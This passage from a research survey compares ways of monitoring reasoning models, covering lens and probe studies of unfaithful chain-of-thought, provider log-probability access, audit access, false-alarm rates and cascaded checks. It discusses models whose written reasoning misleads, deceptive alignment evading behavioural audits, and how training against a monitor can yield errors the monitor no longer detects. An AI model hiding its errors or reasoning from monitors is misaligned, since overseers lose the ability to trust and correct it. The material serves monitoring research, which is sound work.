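Li and colleagues also sorted the mismatches into types and labelled 58.0% of the detections "confabulated" steps, which they interpret as text written after the model had settled on its answer. But the definition requires only that the checks disagree and that $p_t$ barely changes. A step would also qualify if the lens reading stayed near zero after the text had given the answer. They estimate that about 85% of these steps come from traces where the lens was not at least two steps ahead of the text.

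In a sample of 314 traces, the committed answer never changed during such steps. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that no real checking took place. But a step qualifies only if the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02, so the definition almost guarantees this result. Checking that confirms an answer would also leave it unchanged.

In a better test, researchers cut traces at these steps and made the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than when they cut one or two steps away. The gain was 8 points on logical deduction, but MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond showed no measurable difference. The evidence that the remaining reasoning adds nothing is therefore weakest for mathematics and difficult science questions.

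### Whether Patchscopes supports the lens

To validate the lens, Li and colleagues compared it with *Patchscopes*, a method that copies a hidden state into a separate prompt designed to make the model put the state's content into words. On 8,864 steps from three models, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer. In every middle-layer disagreement, only Patchscopes found the correct answer.

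The figures don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the lens is conservative and that any unfaithfulness it detects is real. The same pattern would appear if, at middle layers, the lens never found the answer and Patchscopes found it on 24.4% of steps. The two methods would then agree only on steps where neither found the answer. The lens does sometimes find the answer at the final layer, where it alone did so on 1.5% of steps. But judging its reliability would require knowing how often both methods found the answer.

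The effect of a missed answer depends on whether the miss occurs before or after the text gives the answer. In the ten-step example, if Patchscopes found 578 from step 2, agreement would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and the model would appear to commit even earlier. If the lens found the answer only at step 10 but Patchscopes found it at step 8, when it appeared in the text, agreement would rise from 0.8 to 1.0. If answers were missed at 24.4% of all steps, the true average agreement could be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.863. Li and colleagues' claim that their figures are lower bounds on agreement holds only if the misses occur once the text has given the answer.

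The logit lens may miss answers because it reads a hidden state as a prediction of the next token. If a model has worked out 578 but is about to write "Therefore", the lens may show "Therefore" instead of 578. In one MATH-500 solution, the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at the step that derived it, then 1.00 at the step that stated it. The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four tests, but it also predicts tokens through the unembedding matrix, so both could easily miss the same answers.

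Li and colleagues also changed hidden states along the answer token's direction $d$, a vector of length 1:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the intervention removes the component along $d$. With $\alpha=10$, the largest setting tested, it reverses the component and makes it nine times as large. The strongest effect was on R1 32B, where correctness changed on 11 of 20 ProsQA problems. In some of these runs, the model produced only repeated fragments of the answer word. The direction clearly affects the output, but such a large disturbance isn't evidence that the model had committed to an answer.

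Despite these gaps, a lens can support a claim about an individual trace if it repeatedly shows an answer before the text states it and a forced answer matches. But it can't support an estimate of how much reasoning is unfaithful, such as one based on the 38% of steps where the checks disagreed.

### How far ahead hidden states look

Some tasks give a model little chance to settle on an answer early. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the length of the reasoning from a single hidden state. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3 32B and a Qwen2.5 7B that they trained on those tasks.

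In the parity task, a model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The whole sequence is in the prompt, so a model could in principle compute the answer before writing anything. But for Qwen3 32B, the average probability of the final answer stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 0.94. The models also did little better than chance when they had to answer without reasoning.

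Predictions were better on everyday knowledge questions, where the early states gave a rough indication of the answer. On almost every task, though, the predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave directly, without reasoning. This is another reason to prefer forced answering to a probe. When Xu and colleagues skipped the reasoning if the early prediction was confident, Qwen3 32B skipped it on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 1.2% of GPQA-Diamond questions and no parity problems. Average accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.

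These results conflict less with *Reasoning Theater* than the titles suggest. Both studies found early answers mainly on questions that need little work. Xu and colleagues may have underestimated how much information was present early because they read one token at a time, a method that also failed for Boppana and colleagues. But this can't explain the parity result, because direct answering failed too.

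Decisions can also form late outside mathematics. *Why2Speak* (2026) used hidden states at several points in the reasoning to predict whether models would act or abstain. Over the first three quarters of the trace, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as the text-only baseline of 0.631. It reached 0.976 only at the end.

### An early answer may still be right

A probe for the final answer doesn't measure whether that answer is correct. Its confidence should be just as high when the model has settled on 588 as on 578. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's answers were nearly as accurate when the probe was used to stop its reasoning early as they were with its full reasoning, so many early answers were right. Catching the wrong ones requires a separate check, such as a correctness probe or an independent solution.

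Early commitment to an answer weakens the written reasoning as evidence. If a model forced to answer early already gives 578, the several paragraphs of apparent deliberation that follow are a poor reason to trust that answer more. Parekh and Goyal distinguish when the model settled on its answer from whether the written premises imply that answer and whether the written steps caused it. The written proof may be valid or invalid whether the model settled on its answer early or late.

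The hidden states can also influence the explanation. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict whether a model would use a tool before it wrote any reasoning. Steering the hidden states along the decision's direction reversed 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering Gemma 2 towards "yes" on a sports question made it write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Both experiments show that an internal leaning can produce a misleading explanation, but they don't measure how often this happens without steering.

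Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a case where the model's early leaning was wrong. Qwen3 8B had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts. Jo used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Applied to the hidden states just before the recommendation, the oracle reported "walk" in 10 of 16 traces that recommended walking and in 5 of 6 that recommended driving. On unrelated prompts, it reported "walk" only 17% of the time. The sample is tiny, and the oracle's success depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. But if the pattern holds, detecting the model's early preference for walking wouldn't reveal which traces would end up recommending driving.

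## Choosing between white-box and black-box monitoring

Jo could examine Qwen3 8B's hidden states because the model's weights are open. People who use a commercial model through its provider's interface can't do this, and by late 2026 they often can't get token probabilities either. The choice of monitoring method therefore depends first on what the provider returns.

### Which interfaces return log probabilities

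OpenAI returns log probabilities only with reasoning off. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request whose reasoning effort isn't "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't either. Requests can fail even with reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that such a request for 20 log probabilities per token worked on gpt-5.4 but failed on gpt-5.4-mini.

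Google used to promote access to Gemini's log probabilities. Its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows developers how to print each token's log probability beside those of the alternatives, and LangChain, a software library for building on language models, lists a maximum of 20 alternatives. A forum user, J_Kvt, later found that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two models named in the thread's title, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. A reply confirmed that Gemini 3 models no longer return log probabilities and that this is intentional.

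xAI's *Inference API* lists them as unsupported from grok-4.20 onwards. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software, and that interface ignores requests for log probabilities.

DeepSeek is the exception among these providers. Its *Chat Completions API* offers up to 20 log probabilities per token, and its *Thinking Mode* also returns the reasoning text. Log probabilities aren't listed among the parameters that don't work in thinking mode. However, the option's description mentions only the message's content, which is a separate field from the reasoning, so whether it also returns probabilities for the reasoning needs to be tested.

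Open-weight models have fewer restrictions. DeepInfra, which hosts them for customers, returns up to 20 log probabilities. People who run a model themselves with vLLM, an open-source program, get at most 20 by default but can raise the limit to the whole vocabulary, as *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* explains.

| Model or service | Log probabilities per token | Available with reasoning on |
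|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | None | No |
| Gemini 3 models | None | No |
| grok-4.20 and newer | None | No |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | None | No |
| DeepSeek V4 | Up to 20 | For the answer; unclear for the reasoning |
| Open-weight model on vLLM | Up to the whole vocabulary | Yes |

Chen and colleagues' peak score and Grünefeld and colleagues' uncertainty profiles both need output probabilities from throughout the reasoning trace. They count as "black-box" methods here, but outsiders can't apply them to most of the closed reasoning models in the table. Some interfaces ignore requests for probabilities without returning an error, so a monitor should check that the probabilities have arrived before computing anything from them.

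OpenAI doesn't return the text of its models' reasoning either, so users can't force an answer partway through a trace or run any monitor that reads the reasoning. It does report how many reasoning tokens each response used, so users can still try monitoring trace length, which worked well on MATH-500 in Althoubi's tests but less well on multiple-choice questions.

### What each method costs

A linear probe adds almost no computation. In a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, scoring one token takes 4,096 multiplications, while generating that token takes roughly 8 billion, or one per parameter. Storing the hidden states can be more demanding. At two bytes per number, all of gpt-oss-120b's hidden states for a 20,000-token trace would fill about 4 gigabytes. A monitor can avoid this by scoring each state as the model produces it and then discarding it.

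Most of a probe's cost comes earlier, when researchers generate and label the training traces. Measuring agreement among $k$ answers needs no labels, but it takes $k-1$ extra answers for every question. If training traces are as long as those the monitor will see, a probe trained on $N$ traces uses fewer generated tokens than agreement does once it has monitored more than

$$\frac{N}{k-1}$$

questions. With 10,000 training traces, as in Afzal and colleagues' study, and eight answers per question, the break-even point is about 1,430 questions. With two answers per question, which Del and colleagues found nearly as good as eight when they added the model's stated confidence, it is 10,000. The comparison leaves out the reference answers that the probe's labels require, and the developer has to pay for training again when the model changes.

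Measuring agreement between answers takes a lot of compute when models write long traces. For the two Qwen3 models that Althoubi tested with reasoning on, generating seven extra answers takes about 44,000 tokens per question.

Having a second model read each trace takes less computation. Reading takes about one multiplication per parameter for each token, so a monitor as large as the monitored model does about as much arithmetic as generating one more answer would take, but it finishes sooner because it can process all the tokens at once. The smaller 0.6-billion-parameter monitor that Jeon and colleagues used does about 15% of the arithmetic of the 4-billion-parameter model whose traces it reads. Any reasoning the monitor writes before its verdict adds to the computation.

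Zhao and colleagues' graphs require 34 billion extra weights and a separate analysis of every step. Even Subhnil and colleagues' shortened rollout search takes 26 to 53 continuations per trace. Both methods are better suited to studying a limited number of failures than to monitoring every answer.

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per trace | Labelled traces | When the model changes | Who can check it |
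|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | Token count | None | Some, to set a threshold | Reset the threshold | Any user |
| Token probabilities | Top-k log probabilities | Almost none | Some, to set a threshold | Reset the threshold | Users whose provider returns them |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text of the trace | Almost none | Often thousands | Retest, perhaps retrain | Anyone who can see the trace |
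| Second model as monitor | Text of the trace | About one more answer, if the models are the same size | None, or a few examples | Retest | Anyone who can see the trace and run the monitor |
| Agreement among eight answers | Final answers | Seven more answers | None | Retest | Any user |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | Almost none | Often thousands | Retrain | Only people with internal access |
| Computational graph | Modified copy of the model | Far more than the others | Often thousands | Rebuild the copy and retrain | Only people with internal access |

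Changing the model affects probes most because hidden states have different coordinates in different models. This difference probably explains why Alvarez and Baheri's student detector failed on another model. Lightly fine-tuning the same model may leave the coordinates mostly intact, but the developer would need new labelled traces to check.

One way around this is to have a fixed open-weight model read the monitored model's text and to probe the fixed model's hidden states, as in Ashuach and colleagues' experiments. Its representation space stays the same when the monitored model changes. The relation between wording and errors can still shift, though, so the probe needs retesting even if it doesn't need retraining.

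### The case for internal access

Much of the argument over access concerns audits, in which outsiders examine a system for risks. In early 2024, most outside audits of leading models used black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more access than this.

Their main objection is that a model accepts too many inputs for anyone to understand it from its outputs alone. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their tests can miss rare failures such as backdoors, where a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour. Black-box access also prevents auditors from examining parts of a system separately. If the system has an output filter, for example, they can't tell whether the model would behave well without it.

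Good answers may also hide bad reasoning. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests could correct the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw. A model that has memorised 347+231=578 would pass a test on that sum even if its method of addition were faulty.

With white-box access, auditors can use a model's gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, study its internal mechanisms, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. These are strong reasons to give auditors more access, but they mostly concern finding faults before people rely on the model. A monitor has the narrower task of scoring each new answer. Gradient search and fine-tuning don't help with that, and the paper doesn't show that probes identify wrong answers better than a good reader of the text does.

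Barez and colleagues make the related argument that testing and training based on behaviour can't reliably deal with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well only to hide different goals. They also say it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are good enough to fill this gap.

Probes are hard for outsiders to check because they require access to a model's internals, but a provider could grant that access without releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues propose *de facto white-box* access, which lets auditors run any analysis on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying its parameters. An auditor could then train a probe on a closed model and test the provider's claims about its own probes. Access for outside evaluators was still under discussion in 2026, when Charnock and colleagues published their paper on expanding it.

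Providers already run monitors that outsiders can't examine. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment during normal operation and raises alerts when it considers them necessary. The developer guide describes this monitor only briefly, without giving error rates or specifying whether it uses text, hidden states or both. For a user deciding how much to rely on such a monitor, its error rates matter more than its inputs.

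### The case for outputs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. This access requires the least from the provider, and the same test works on any model because it doesn't depend on the model's internals. Auditors can query the system as often as they need and measure the behavior users encounter. A probe may instead detect a leaning that never affects the answer.

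Black-box monitoring saves a good deal of work because it doesn't depend on the model's internals. A company that uses models from three providers can give all their answers to the same text monitor, with the same instructions and without labelled traces for each model. With probes, it would need three separate ones, and a score of 0.7 from one wouldn't necessarily mean the same as 0.7 from another. Other researchers can also repeat a black-box experiment using only an account with the model's provider.

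Both advantages of black-box monitoring have limits. A test shows how the model behaves only on the inputs and model version tested. Outside researchers also depend on the provider to keep the interface unchanged. For example, a published result based on Gemini's token probabilities may no longer be reproducible on the newer models, even though the method counts as black-box.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* and Casper and colleagues' paper disagree less than they appear to. The first sets a minimum and leaves open when auditors need more, while Casper and colleagues argue that the minimum isn't enough for a rigorous audit.

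### A benchmark where a text monitor falls short

It isn't obvious that any other method would do better than a capable language model that can read the whole trace. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks to test this. Most involve predicting what a model will do next, detecting that someone has intervened in its reasoning, or estimating how its answers would vary if it tried again. These tasks differ from predicting wrong answers, but researchers use the same methods for both.

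The text monitor was GPT-5.2, which read the reasoning and was given either instructions alone or instructions with a few labelled examples. It was compared with three kinds of probe and a word-frequency classifier, all trained on labelled data for each task. The main measure was the share of positive cases a method classified correctly multiplied by the share of negative cases it classified correctly. A method that gets 80% of each right scores 0.64, a coin toss scores 0.25, and a method that always answers "yes" scores zero.

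The best trained classifier beat the best version of the text monitor on six of the nine tasks. On data unlike the training data, the trained classifiers also did slightly better on average across the seven main tasks, but no method was best on every task.

The clearest win came from predicting whether Qwen3 32B was about to stop reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues cut its traces just before it stated an answer and sampled 50 continuations from each cut. They labelled a cut positive if the model stopped reasoning after 20 to 60 tokens in at least 45 continuations, negative if it was still reasoning after 200 tokens in at least 45, and discarded the rest. Longer traces are more likely to be near their end, so they balanced the two classes at each length to prevent classifiers from relying on length alone.

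All three probes had AUROCs above 0.90 when trained on other subjects and tested on mathematics puzzles. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on the main measure, largely because it nearly always predicted that the model would stop. With thresholds chosen on unfamiliar data, the GPT-5.2 versions that gave a confidence score answered "yes" in 93% of cases, although only half were positive. At that rate, even a perfect ranking would score at most 0.14. With familiar tuning data, these versions ranked cases slightly better than chance (AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.62), so the below-chance score understates how much they detected.

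These results aren't strong evidence for using hidden states, because the word-frequency classifier also did well. Only this classifier and a probe that combines hidden states from the whole trace scored clearly above chance across the main tasks. The classifier uses only the text, so training on labelled examples probably explains much of the advantage over GPT-5.2. A language model fine-tuned on the same examples would be a fairer comparison for the probes. In Kirin's first experiment, a fine-tuned model of this kind matched the probe.

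The choice of tasks also favours the trained classifiers. Ivanova and colleagues wanted problems that would encourage better methods, so they looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 did badly. The trained classifiers won on six of these nine tasks, but they may not win as often on other tasks. The researchers also tried only one monitor model, at medium reasoning effort, and don't claim that a better monitor or prompt would fail.

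### How often an alarm is right

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of a model's traces are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 traces, 50 are wrong and 950 are correct. The detector flags 40 wrong traces and 190 correct ones, so the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.80}{0.05\times0.80+0.95\times0.20}=\frac{40}{230}\approx 17\%.$$

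This detector is better than many real ones. Its AUROC would be about 0.88 if the scores of wrong and correct traces were normally distributed with equal spread. Under the same assumptions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.81, which Subhnil and colleagues' confidence probe reached, would have to flag about 34% of the correct traces to catch 80% of the errors, and only 11% of its alarms would be right.

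The figure also changes when the model improves. If a new version gets only 1% of its answers wrong and the detector performs as before, 4% of the detector's alarms will be right. A monitor that was useful for the old model may then waste more of reviewers' time than it saves, even though its AUROC hasn't changed.

### Following a cheap check with a costlier one

Running a second check on the flagged traces can remove many false alarms. If the check catches 90% of wrong traces and flags 5% of correct ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it will flag 36 of the 40 wrong traces and 9 or 10 of the 190 correct ones. The remaining alarms are then right 79% of the time. The table compares this with other arrangements for the same 1,000 traces.

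| Arrangement | Traces given the second check | Errors caught, of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 0 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Second check only | 1,000 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| Both, independent mistakes | 230 | 36 | 10 | 79% |
| Both, with a looser first threshold | 523 | 43 | 24 | 64% |
| Both, correlated mistakes | 230 | 38 | 38 | 50% |

If the second check measures agreement among eight answers, it uses about 44,000 extra tokens per question. Applying it only to the flagged traces lowers the average to about 10,200.

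The second check examines only the traces that the first one flags, so the pair can't catch any error that the first one misses. In the fourth row, the first check has a lower threshold, which catches 95% of the errors but also flags half of the correct traces. The pair then catches 43 errors instead of 36, but more than twice as many traces need the more resource-intensive second check.

The last row shows the case where both checks make the same mistakes. The second check still catches 90% of all errors and flags 5% of all correct traces, but 38 of its 48 false alarms now fall on traces that the first check also flagged. Half of the final alarms are false, about the same as with the second check alone, so the first check still saves computation but no longer makes the alarms more reliable.

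Signals are likely to make correlated mistakes because many of them respond to the difficulty of the question. A correct answer to a hard problem may have a long trace, high entropy and a suspicious hidden state, so combining these signals won't remove the false alarm. A model that wrongly gives 588 every time it adds 347 and 231 may have low entropy and also pass an agreement check. Correlation also reduces the benefit of sending a trace for review when either check flags it. In this example, the correlated checks would together miss three of the 50 errors, compared with one if they were independent.

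The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence where possible. Tan and colleagues found that unrelated models seldom made the same consistent error on factual questions, so another model's answer may be more useful than another sample from the same model. For arithmetic, a calculator is better than either. Researchers should measure the second check's error rates on traces that the first check has flagged, since its rates on ordinary traces can be misleading.

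### Training against a monitor

Any of these detectors can become less reliable if developers use it to train the model. If training rewards traces that a monitor doesn't flag, the model can earn the reward by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes the monitor doesn't detect, and the number of alarms falls either way. For example, the model might stop writing "wait, let me check" even though it checks its work no more carefully, or its hidden states might change so that an existing probe no longer responds to its errors.

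A weaker form of the problem arises when developers compare several versions of a model and release the one that triggers the fewest alarms, because this also favours versions whose errors the monitor misses. To check whether a model has really improved, developers need newly labelled traces and preferably a second monitor that was not used in training or selection.

### What more logits would give away

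Returning full logits would help outside monitors, but it would also disclose the model's last hidden state, up to a linear map. Users' inputs are also at risk if someone else obtains the logits. Fedzechkina and colleagues warn that final logits can be almost as vulnerable to information extraction as full internals, because they carry image details not mentioned in the question.

A provider could reduce this risk by computing the signal itself and returning only the result, such as one entropy value per token or one probe score per answer. This would still disclose some information, but far less than returning 200,000 logits. Users could measure the monitor's error rates by comparing its scores with outcomes on problems whose answers they know, without access to the logits or hidden states.
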